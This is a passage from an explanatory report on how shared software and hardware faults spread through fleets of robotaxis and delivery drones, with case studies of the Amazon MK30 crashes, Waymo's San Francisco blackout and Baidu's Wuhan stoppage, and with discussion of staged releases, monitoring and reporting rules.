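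Accounts differ about what set off the false readings. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The database entry lists visual flying conditions, but light rain can fall in good visibility, so the entry doesn't show whether it was raining. If the final report is right, the trigger is less certain than the press accounts suggest, although the update is still the cause.

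Bloomberg's sources also pointed to a hardware change. The earlier MK27 had two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in when the drone lands, which Amazon removed from the MK30. The MK27's software registered a landing only if two of its three sensors (the two switches and the lidar) agreed. If that rule worked as described, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not have been enough to register a landing. Amazon called the report misleading, denied that keeping the switches would have prevented the crashes, and said that it had found other ways to provide their function.

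The staged approach worked in one respect, because the fault destroyed two test drones at a closed site, away from customers' houses. But the second crash exposed a weakness in the trial. The MK30 flies at about 67 miles an hour and up to 7.5 miles from its base, so the second drone was probably already in the air when the first one fell. Ordering it to land would not have saved it, because landing triggered the fault. For the first flights of a new version, an operator should let one drone complete its whole mission before the next takes off.

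A British accident in April 2024 involved the same kind of test with a single aircraft. According to the accident report reproduced by CHIRP (2025), a British aviation-safety reporting programme, a Malloy T005 drone was flying at White Waltham Airfield to check an update to its flight-control software when it climbed, veered left and came down on two unoccupied aircraft. The drone was damaged beyond economic repair. Testing on one drone prevented any fault in the update from crashing others, but the test site still needed more empty space around it.

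### Choosing the trial group

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) defines a canary test as an experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new version. Random assignment matters because operators may otherwise choose a quiet suburb, where a mistake does less harm, or the newest cars, which have the fewest hardware problems.

Testing an update on easier roads can hide a fault. Suppose the trial cars drive on roads where the old version fails half as often as it does across the whole fleet. If the new version fails 50 per cent more often than the old one on the same roads, the trial cars will have 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the fleet's usual failure rate, and the update will look like a 25 per cent improvement. Comparing this week's trial cars with last month's fleet can be misleading too if the weather has changed. To avoid both problems, some cars on the same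 roads should keep the old version throughout the trial.

An operator can draw 5 per cent of its cars separately from each city, hardware generation and shift, rather than from one list, so that no group is missing by chance. Even then, small groups provide little evidence. If 5 per cent of the cars have an older camera and 5 per cent of those get the update, the updated cars with that camera drive only 15,000 miles a week. A fault that affects only cars with the older camera, once per 100,000 miles, would take 20 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing. To find it sooner, the operator would have to include most of the cars with the older camera in the trial, or test them separately.

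Random selection conflicts with caution in the first stages, because twenty cars with safety drivers are easier to supervise in one city than in ten. An operator can reasonably start in one city, as long as it doesn't treat a good result there as evidence about other cities.

### What a staged release misses

A trial can reveal a fault only if the trial cars encounter the conditions that trigger it. Suppose a new version fails in 1 of every 100 encounters with a stopped school bus, and each car encounters one every ten school days. The 225 cars in a 5 per cent trial would need about 300 encounters, or about 13 school days, for a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault. In July the trial could run for weeks without any encounters. Operators should therefore count encounters with known hazards as well as miles, and extend the trial or stage the missing encounters on a test track.

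That doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of or that are very rare. If a city has a major blackout once every five years, a four-week trial has about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one.

Amazon found a trigger of this kind after the MK30 had begun delivering to customers. Operating in Phoenix as well as Texas, where the air is less dusty, helped Amazon notice that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor. It reported no safety problem in flight but stopped all commercial deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the software. UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause. On 12 March the FAA approved the plan for testing the updates, and deliveries had resumed by the end of that month, according to FLYING's *Amazon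 Drone Delivery is Back in Action*.

Some faults appear only when many machines run the new version. During the San Francisco blackout, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. If an update had introduced the requests for confirmation at dark signals, and only 5 per cent of those cars had received it, about 41 cars would have been sending requests. The remote assistance staff could probably have answered them, and the trial would have looked successful. Two cars that block each other because they behave the same way are also less likely to meet when only one car in twenty behaves that way. Operators can look for these faults by simulating a whole fleet or, after an update has passed the random trial, by giving it to every car in one district.

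Other faults take time to develop. If a program slowly fills a car's memory and crashes after 20 days without a restart, a one-week trial will miss it.

### Going back to the old version

Returning to the previous version is called a rollback. A common design gives each machine two storage areas. The new version goes into the spare one while the machine is parked, and the old version stays in the other. If the new version fails its start-up checks, the machine can start from the old one without downloading anything. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes a similar procedure for robots and vehicles, which automatically restores the old version if the new one crashes or fails its trial, and logs the event.

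Rollback is harder if the machines differ. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a laboratory demonstration with two simulated vehicle types that had the same version of the brake software but different versions of the air conditioning and airbag software. Each type needed its own rollback package, and both retrieved the right one. Operators of a real fleet may also have to restore the maps and calibration data that went with the old version.

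In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, to a limited group of customers. Some drivers reported false collision warnings and unexpected braking, and Tesla rolled the update back within about a day. Its recall covered 11,704 cars. Tesla blamed a communication failure between two chips in the car, which disturbed the neural networks that process video. This suggests the fault was in conventional software rather than the trained networks. Limiting the release kept the fault away from most Tesla owners, but nearly 12,000 cars is a large first stage.

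In July 2024, the computer-security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company already released new versions of its main program in stages, but not data files of this type. Although the cause was conventional software, a robotaxi operator would have the same gap if it released its driving software in stages but sent new maps to all its cars immediately.

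A rollback also cannot undo what has already happened on the road. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* mentions a Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power. Restoring the old software would get such a vehicle moving again but would not help a driver who had already lost power in fast traffic.

The main argument against releasing every update slowly is that the old version may have dangerous faults too. Suppose the old version has a known fault that causes one failure per 100,000 miles, and the update repairs it. If the operator takes four weeks to go through the stages in the first table, the cars still waiting for the repair will have about 220 failures. With one day per stage, they will have about 32. But a hurried repair may not work, or may add a new fault to every car. The operator can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping all its cars away from whatever triggers the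 fault while it tests the repair, as Waymo did with flooded roads.

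## Monitoring the fleet and noticing a shared fault

If a fault is too rare to show up during a staged release, it will first appear in ordinary service, usually on one machine. The operator then has to work out whether the other machines have it too. How long that takes depends on what the first machine recorded and whether anyone connects that recording with similar ones from the rest of the fleet.

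### Monitors on board

The simplest monitors check that each sensor's data make sense. A camera that delivers the same picture 20 times in a row has frozen. If a drone's laser altimeter reads zero while its air-pressure sensor reads 200 feet, one of them is wrong, and the drone should not switch off its motors. A check like this might have prevented the Pendleton crashes.

Sensor checks don't help when a healthy camera takes a clear picture and the neural network misreads it. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe two monitors for this problem. The first, called the function monitor, compares perception models that use different sensors:

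1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.
2. It ignores everything outside the zone, because the models often disagree harmlessly about distant objects.
3. For each object inside, it compares the type, distance and size that the different models report.
4. If they differ by more than a limit set in a hazard analysis, it raises a flag and saves the sensor data.

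The second, the anomaly monitor, looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. It can use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar things less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error in one part of the picture suggests something new. In the full design, the car then switches to a simpler method with no trained parts. This method clusters nearby laser points and classifies them by fixed rules about size and shape, such as treating a box as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

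Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the laser model found no vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the function monitor flagged the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The training images included nobody lying down, so the anomaly monitor raised a flag and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception model with the recording. When they repeated the test, the model recognised a pedestrian and the monitor raised no flag.

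These tests show that the monitors can work, but Aslam and colleagues give no rates of missed or false alarms, and they did not test the switch to the simpler method. They used only two perception models, which is enough to detect a disagreement but not to settle it by majority vote. The second run repeated the scene used for retraining, so the model might still miss a person lying on a different road.

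Vehicles in a fleet also share their monitoring software. If the camera and laser models were trained on the same recordings, both may miss the same rare object, and the function monitor will detect no disagreement. One false alarm per 10,000 miles that triggers an emergency stop would be a minor problem for a single test car, but at that rate Waymo's fleet would make 86 needless stops a day. An operator could therefore let weak signals trigger only a recording and reserve emergency stops for strong ones.

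### Sorting failures into kinds

A large fleet produces more recordings than people can watch. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used general-purpose AI models to sort failures automatically. Their software starts at the moment of each failure and works backwards and forwards in time, keeping a video frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A model that can interpret images then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A language model sorts these explanations into groups. Because the groups depend on how the request is worded, it does this several times with different wordings and merges the results. Finally, it assigns each failure to the best-fitting groups and marks those that fit none.

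Gupta and colleagues first tested the method on robots doing kitchen tasks, where experts had already labelled the failures. The suggested cause matched the experts' in 76 of 100 simulated failures but only 17 of 30 real ones, as judged by a language model. The method was better at grouping failures than at explaining them, and its groups covered all eight of the experts' categories. The team used models from 2025, so newer ones would probably explain more of the failures correctly.

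An operator can find a shared fault even if many of the explanations are wrong. If a fault causes five failures and the software has a 17 in 30 chance of explaining each one correctly, at least two will end up in the right group nearly 90 per cent of the time, provided the errors are independent. If the software instead makes the same mistake every time, the failures will still be grouped together, but under a misleading name. Gupta and colleagues warn that the explanations can be plausible and wrong, so engineers should investigate each group rather than accept its name as a diagnosis.

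No self-driving company had published suitable failure logs, so the driving test used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers. The software found groups such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, which closely resembled a list that the US Department of Transportation already used. Gupta and colleagues then gave the list of groups to a model that predicts crashes from video. Its F1 score, which is high only if a monitor catches most crashes and raises few false alarms, rose from 54 to 71 per cent, and from 70 to 78 per cent on videos from another collection. Warnings came 0.61 seconds ahead on average. A car at 40 mph covers 11 metres in that time, so it could start braking but usually not stop.

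Groups can also guide retraining. An indoor robot in the same study often hit thin objects and blank walls. After the researchers collected 40,000 more training samples in places with such hazards, its failure rate fell from 46 to 18 per cent. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34 per cent.

An operator can miss a shared fault if it groups incidents too broadly or too narrowly. If engineers had filed Waymo's school-bus violations under "failure to give way", a dozen cases might have gone unnoticed among hundreds of others. If they had grouped the violations by street, almost every case would have looked unique.

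### Alarms on fleet-wide rates

Once failures are in groups, the operator can count each kind and set an alarm for when the count rises. Imagine a fleet that averages four unexplained stops a day until a fault doubles the rate to eight. The simplest alarm, a control chart with a fixed limit, goes off when the stops in one day reach that limit. If the stops are independent, a Poisson distribution gives these results:

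| Alarm when a day has at least | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 stops | 20 days | 2 days |
| 10 stops | 4 months | 3.5 days |
| 11 stops | About a year | 5.4 days |
| 12 stops | 3 years | 9 days |

A fixed limit wastes information, because with a limit of 11 stops, a whole week of 10 a day would not set off the alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day:

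new score = old score + today's stops − 6 (or 0, if the result is negative)

Each day, the count minus 6 is added to the score. The 6 is halfway between the normal rate of 4 a day and the doubled rate of 8. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 6. If the score starts at 0 and the counts on four successive days are 7, 9, 6 and 8, the score rises to 1, then 4, stays at 4, and reaches 6 on the fourth day, setting off the alarm.

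This CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once a year, like the fixed limit of 11, but it detects a doubling of the rate after 3.6 days on average instead of 5.4. The advantage is greater for smaller changes. If the rate rises from four stops a day to six, the chart takes about 12 days to detect the change and the fixed limit takes about 23.

An operator that tracks 20 kinds of failure in ten cities needs 200 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm a year, staff will investigate a false alarm about every two days. The expected number of failures on each chart must also rise with mileage. Waymo had 3.7 times as many cars in November 2026 as in May 2025, and a chart that wasn't adjusted for this would have raised an alarm even if the cars had become safer.

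A foggy morning could also trigger a chart's alarm even if nobody had changed the software. Staff should still investigate, since the fog may have exposed an existing flaw.

### What a second failure tells the operator

Serious failures are usually too rare to track on a chart, so an operator may have to decide after only two cases whether the fleet shares a fault. Bayes' rule shows why the second case is such strong evidence that it does.

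Consider a car that does something no car in the fleet has done before, such as reversing into a junction. Engineers might give a 10 per cent chance to a flaw that every car has and 90 per cent to something peculiar to that car, such as a damaged sensor. If the flaw is shared, they expect a 50 per cent chance that another car will do the same within a day. If it is not, the chance of an unrelated repeat that day is 1 in 1,000. When a second car does reverse into a junction, the odds of a shared flaw become:

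odds after = odds before × (chance of a repeat if shared / chance if not) = 1/9 × 0.5/0.001 ≈ 56

Odds of 56 to 1 correspond to a probability of 98 per cent. Even engineers who had initially put the probability at 1 per cent would now put it at 83 per cent. If the day passes without a repeat, the probability falls only from 10 to about 5 per cent, so one such day is weak evidence that the fleet is sound.

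The calculation depends on how similar the two failures are. If the engineers count any awkward manoeuvre as a repeat, an unrelated manoeuvre might qualify on 30 per cent of days. A repeat would then be 65 per cent likely with a shared flaw and 30 per cent likely without one, so seeing one would raise the probability of a shared flaw only from 10 to 19 per cent.

Two matching failures can also have a common cause outside the machines, as when two drones fly into the same crane.

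### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about 1.25 miles from the company's delivery centre. The date comes from NTSB records on NTSB Reports, an independent website.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew does its morning rooftop scan and finds no obstruction |
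| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58:04 | It begins to drop from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane |

The crane driver felt the first impact, stopped work and was assessing the strike when the second drone hit. The driver estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet and that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet. The planned flight height was about 200 feet, so the route would have cleared the boom by less than three feet. The crane had only paint marks, but both drones were badly damaged and there was a battery fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, although The Washington Times (2025) quotes a police sergeant saying that one person received treatment for smoke inhalation.

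The second drone stayed at the delivery centre for more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule against launching on a route where a drone has just disappeared would have kept it there. The public record does not show when Amazon's staff learned of the loss or whether they had such a rule.

One unexplained loss is enough to justify holding the next flight. If there is a 10 per cent chance that something on the route brought the first drone down, and a 50 per cent chance that it would also bring down the next, each further flight has a 5 per cent chance of crashing. If the normal risk is 1 in 10,000, that is 500 times as high. A short hold delays only a few parcels. Grounding every MK30 in the country would be much more expensive, so the operator could reasonably wait for stronger evidence before doing that.

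Hourly obstacle scans could also have protected both drones, because the ground crew would have found the crane before nine o'clock. The crew scanned only twice a day, with the next scan due around midday, so a crane could stand in the route for hours before anyone looked. The drones might also have detected the crane themselves, since Amazon advertises that the MK30 can detect and avoid obstacles. Nobody has publicly explained why neither drone avoided it.

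Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on 2 October and resumed them the next day. According to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, the company completed an internal review, said it was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology were at fault, and added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) told the FAA, in comments on the proposed Part 108 quoted by FLYING, that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested "a systemic problem exists that must be examined and addressed". It declined to speculate about the cause but questioned the collision-avoidance technology that drone companies use. AOPA had an interest in the matter because it opposed the FAA's plan to give drones right of way over some crewed aircraft.

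The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The association was right that two strikes in nine minutes pointed to a common cause. But the crane was part of that cause, and each drone may have worked as Amazon intended. The system as a whole still failed, because Amazon relied on a scan almost three hours old and the drones did not make up for it.

Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that this class of investigation is meant to find underlying safety issues. NTSB Reports lists both cases as factual reports without a probable cause, and no final report seems to have followed. The documented weakness is in operating procedure, and the record does not establish whether the perception software contributed.

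Amazon has also had two similar accidents a year apart. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, caught an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, then landed safely. On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while leaving a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and crashed onto a garage. By then Amazon was making nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. A second strike after so many flights is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than one nine minutes after the first would be, but it still gives engineers good reason to check how the MK30 detects thin cables above it. Incomplete mapping could also be the cause, and no investigator has published a finding.

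### What companies must report

If an operator misses a pattern, or recognises it and does nothing, a regulator may still find it in incident reports. In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes in which an automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. The company must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag inflated. For driverless cars, the five-day limit also applies when a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

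A company must report an alleged crash even if it knows of the crash only from the press and has not confirmed it. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order does not cover failures that do not involve a crash. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, and a school district reported the violations. The order also would not cover a hundred cars stuck at junctions unless they contributed to a crash.

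Monthly reports can also be slow. A company that learns of a minor crash on 1 June has until 15 July to report it, and in those 44 days Waymo's fleet would drive about 38 million miles. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, their account of what happened, and whether the car was inside its operating domain. If NHTSA agrees, outside researchers cannot tell whether ten similar crashes involved the same version.

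In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged, rejecting requests to add near misses and fleet mileage (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It argued that near-miss reports would increase the burden on companies, and that the order exists to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates, but without mileage it can't tell whether a rise in reported crashes comes from a worse controller or a larger fleet. It plans to turn the order, which is due to expire in 2028, into a permanent regulation.

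UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor cars on the road for safety-relevant incidents, including those that are not crashes. They must correct any safety gaps they find and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. Looking for faults is therefore a condition of approval, but how useful it is depends on the manufacturer's judgement, because the manufacturer is the first to decide what counts as a gap.

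The FAA requires a report when a drone causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property, according to Javed in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. The Tolleson crane had no structural damage, so the loss of two drones in nine minutes might not have required a report under the damage threshold alone.

### Sharing failures between companies

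Aleksandar Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation-safety researcher, argues in Issues in Science and Technology that robotaxi companies should learn from one another's failures as airlines do. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over. The software did not detect that she was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. The two companies had different controllers, but both cars kept moving after a collision when they should have stopped.

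Bauranov contrasts this with the Air France crash of 2009, in which ice disabled the speed sensors and the pilots kept the aircraft in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on its A330s and A340s, other manufacturers tested theirs, and pilots at airlines around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls. He proposes four changes for driverless vehicles:

- a common set of categories for incidents, so that regulators can compare companies
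- power for NHTSA to order every company to test for a dangerous behaviour found in one fleet, correct it and prove the correction by a deadline
- wider reporting, including near misses, emergency braking, sensor faults and takeovers by remote staff
- independent, public analysis of the most serious incidents

He would also add a confidential channel for reporting near misses without punishment. NHTSA's orders would describe the behaviour, such as moving after a collision, and each company would decide how to change its software. This answers the objection that companies' controllers differ too much for one company's fix to work in another's cars.

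NHTSA's point about the burden of reporting is stronger. If Waymo's cars braked hard once per 10,000 miles and each event needed a report, the company would file about 31,000 reports a year. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours, so these would take about 63,000 hours, over three times its estimate for the whole industry under the present order. Companies could avoid most of this work by sending automatic counts by software version and mileage, with full reports only for the worst cases. But NHTSA would need people to analyse the data, and Bauranov notes that it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

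Fixing a fault the same way in every fleet can also introduce a new shared fault. If every company responded to an order by making its cars stop immediately after any contact, a minor bump on a level crossing could leave any company's car in front of a train. Orders that specify a result and require testing in varied situations would reduce this risk but not remove it.

American policy in 2026 has moved both toward and away from closer oversight. In June NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making companies more open about them (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July it wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). The transport secretary also asked Congress that month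 for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. The letter resembles the first step of Bauranov's proposal because it alerted the whole industry to a shared hazard, but a warning does not require each company to prove that it has corrected the problem.

For now, sharing reports between companies would help less than it did in aviation, because Waymo dominates the American market and its logs already contain most of the evidence about rare failures. Giving independent investigators access to those logs would probably reveal more than collecting reports from several much smaller fleets.

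## When the safe response of one machine blocks a city

When a monitor detects a problem, the machine has to respond before anyone at the operator has looked at the recording. Its fallback manoeuvre, also called a minimal risk manoeuvre, should leave it somewhere it can wait for help. The controller normally plans this manoeuvre for one machine, without considering the rest of the fleet. If a hundred machines have the same problem at once, they will probably all respond the same way.

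### How a machine chooses its fallback

Several kinds of problem can trigger a fallback in a car:

- a part fails, such as a camera, a brake or the main computer
- conditions leave the operating domain, for example because snow starts to fall
- the controller cannot work out how to proceed
- the car hits something
- the car loses its connection to the operator

A typical sequence has five steps:

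1. The controller checks what still works. A car with a dead front camera may be unable to cross three lanes safely, while a car that has only lost its data link can drive as well as before.
2. It finds the stopping places within reach, such as the shoulder, a side street or the depot.
3. It compares the risk of driving to each place with the risk of standing there.
4. It turns on the hazard lights, drives to the chosen place and stops.
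5. It reports its position, if it can, and staff either clear it to continue or send someone to collect it.

| Fallback | When it suits one machine | Problem if a hundred do it together |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Steering or sensors are failing | Stopped cars close roads |
| Pull over | The car can still see and steer | Kerb space runs out |
| Continue to a safe place | Only the data link has failed | Queues form outside depots |
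| Land at once (drone) | A motor or battery is failing | Some drones find no clear ground |
| Return to base (drone) | The control link has failed | Drones arrive faster than they can land |

Neither pulling over nor stopping in the lane is always the safest response. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, when it should have stayed where it was. On a fast road, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind.

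Stopping in lane is reasonable for one car partly because someone will soon come to move it. Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews and each takes half an hour to clear a car. A hundred cars that break down on different days stand in the road for 50 hours in total. If they all break down at once, the last ten wait five hours, and the total rises to 275 hours. The crews will probably take longer than that, because the stopped cars are in their way.

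### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest documented stoppage of this kind involved Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the traffic police began at around 8:57 pm. Videos showed cars stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

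At least 100 of the more than 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan stopped, according to a Reuters report cited in Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the fleet at only about 400. On these figures, the failure stopped roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fleet, and nobody has publicly explained why it did not stop the rest.

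Passengers could open the doors, but some did not dare to get out into fast traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that a Mr Lu's car stopped on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. The SOS button did not help, and calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. At about 10 pm, after nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at around 11 pm. If those times are right, his car stopped almost an hour before the police received their first calls.

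Another passenger had an easier time. The screen displayed a five-minute wait for help, and nobody had come after ten minutes. But customer service answered the SOS call in under 20 seconds, and the passenger walked away.

The police reported no injuries. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, reports several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars in time.

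The police's preliminary finding was a system failure, a term that covers almost any cause. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that made them stop where they were. Customer service also told passengers that the network was at fault. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although a Wuhan transport official had said in April that the findings would be made public. The public record therefore suggests, but does not establish, that communications and the design of the fallback were responsible. It contains no evidence that a trained model failed.

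Mr Lu's car eventually reached the shoulder, but his account does not show that it could have moved without help. The connection may have returned by 10 pm, or staff may have sent the car an instruction. If the car had lost only its connection, a different fallback might have taken it to the shoulder within a minute.

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April, and the stoppage led China to temporarily halt new robotaxi licences. By 3 August customers could order cars again in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler traffic, and in one of them users waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August the service updated its passenger terms. Customers who order a ride now accept network failures, lost communications and power cuts as known risks, but drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi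 have not agreed to those risks.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote assistance. This is also a fallback, and it is sensible if the answer comes within seconds.

Waymo and the city each gave the California Public Utilities Commission an account of the day. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency management departments.

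| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the blackout and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | City |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
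| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | City |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time | City |

Waymo emphasised that in over 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 64 or so, someone had to collect the car, which in some cases was already parked out of the way. Journalists who reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis confused stops with cars; only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area.

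The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents. The city considers its figures too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

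The phone line for emergency services also caused delays. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. This tied up dispatchers on a day when they received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual.

### Why remote assistance runs out

An operator can save money by having a small team support a large fleet, because cars rarely need help at the same time. The average number of staff busy with requests is:

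staff busy = number of cars × length of a request / time between requests from one car

If each of 1,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help once every two hours, about four people are busy on average (1,000 × 30 / 7,200). Requests come at irregular intervals, so the operator needs some spare staff. With ten people on duty, only about one request in 90 would wait.

If a blackout makes each car request help every two minutes, the same formula gives 250 people. The table shows what happens with fewer people, assuming each car drives for 90 seconds after an answer and then waits for the next one.

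| Staff on duty | Average wait for an answer | Cars moving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 minutes | 30 of 1,000 |
| 125 | 2 minutes | 375 |
| 250 | About 2 seconds | About 740 |

Ten people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. This would leave 97 per cent of the fleet stopped, even though the same team could handle almost every request immediately on a normal day.

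Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covered a March city hearing on the blackout. If all 70 worked at once and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer every car once every 21 minutes. If they helped only the 829 cars in San Francisco, they could answer each one about every six minutes, but nobody would be left to help cars in other cities.

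The number of dark signals does not fully explain the backlog. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed 30 seconds of help, spread evenly over eleven hours, five or six people could have handled them. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer or failed to get through. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* said that the power cut had affected local connectivity, which delayed some confirmations. More staff would not have shortened those delays.

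Some Chinese cities set minimum staffing levels. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, describes Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026. They require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with approval. A fleet of 1,000 would need at least 334 officers, more than the 250 in the example. Waymo has about one remote worker for every 43 cars, but its staff mainly respond when a car requests guidance, whereas safety officers supervise the vehicles. A high ratio of staff to vehicles cancels much of the savings from not employing drivers, and remote staff cannot help if the connection fails.

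Shanghai also requires operators to send someone to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. An operator can easily do this for one car, but would need many crews on standby to do it for a hundred.

### Deciding without a connection

The most direct remedy for a stoppage like Wuhan's is to let each car that loses its connection decide for itself what to do. China has included this in its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars. The standard covers Level 3 vehicles, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within their operating domain.

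China's industry ministry published a draft standard for automated driving systems for comment on 16 June 2026. According to 数智研究社, the draft requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that Level 4 systems must manage risk without relying on remote assistance for driving. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that China issued the final standard on 30 July and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the June draft, already approved models would get another 13 months to comply.

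An earlier draft was more specific about where to stop. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) reports that it required the system to be able to change lanes and reach a place where it would not obstruct traffic when the user could not take over. But the law firm notes that the draft relied on words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" without defining them. An approval authority could decide that stopping in lane is reasonable after testing one car on a track, and that decision would apply to every copy of the model.

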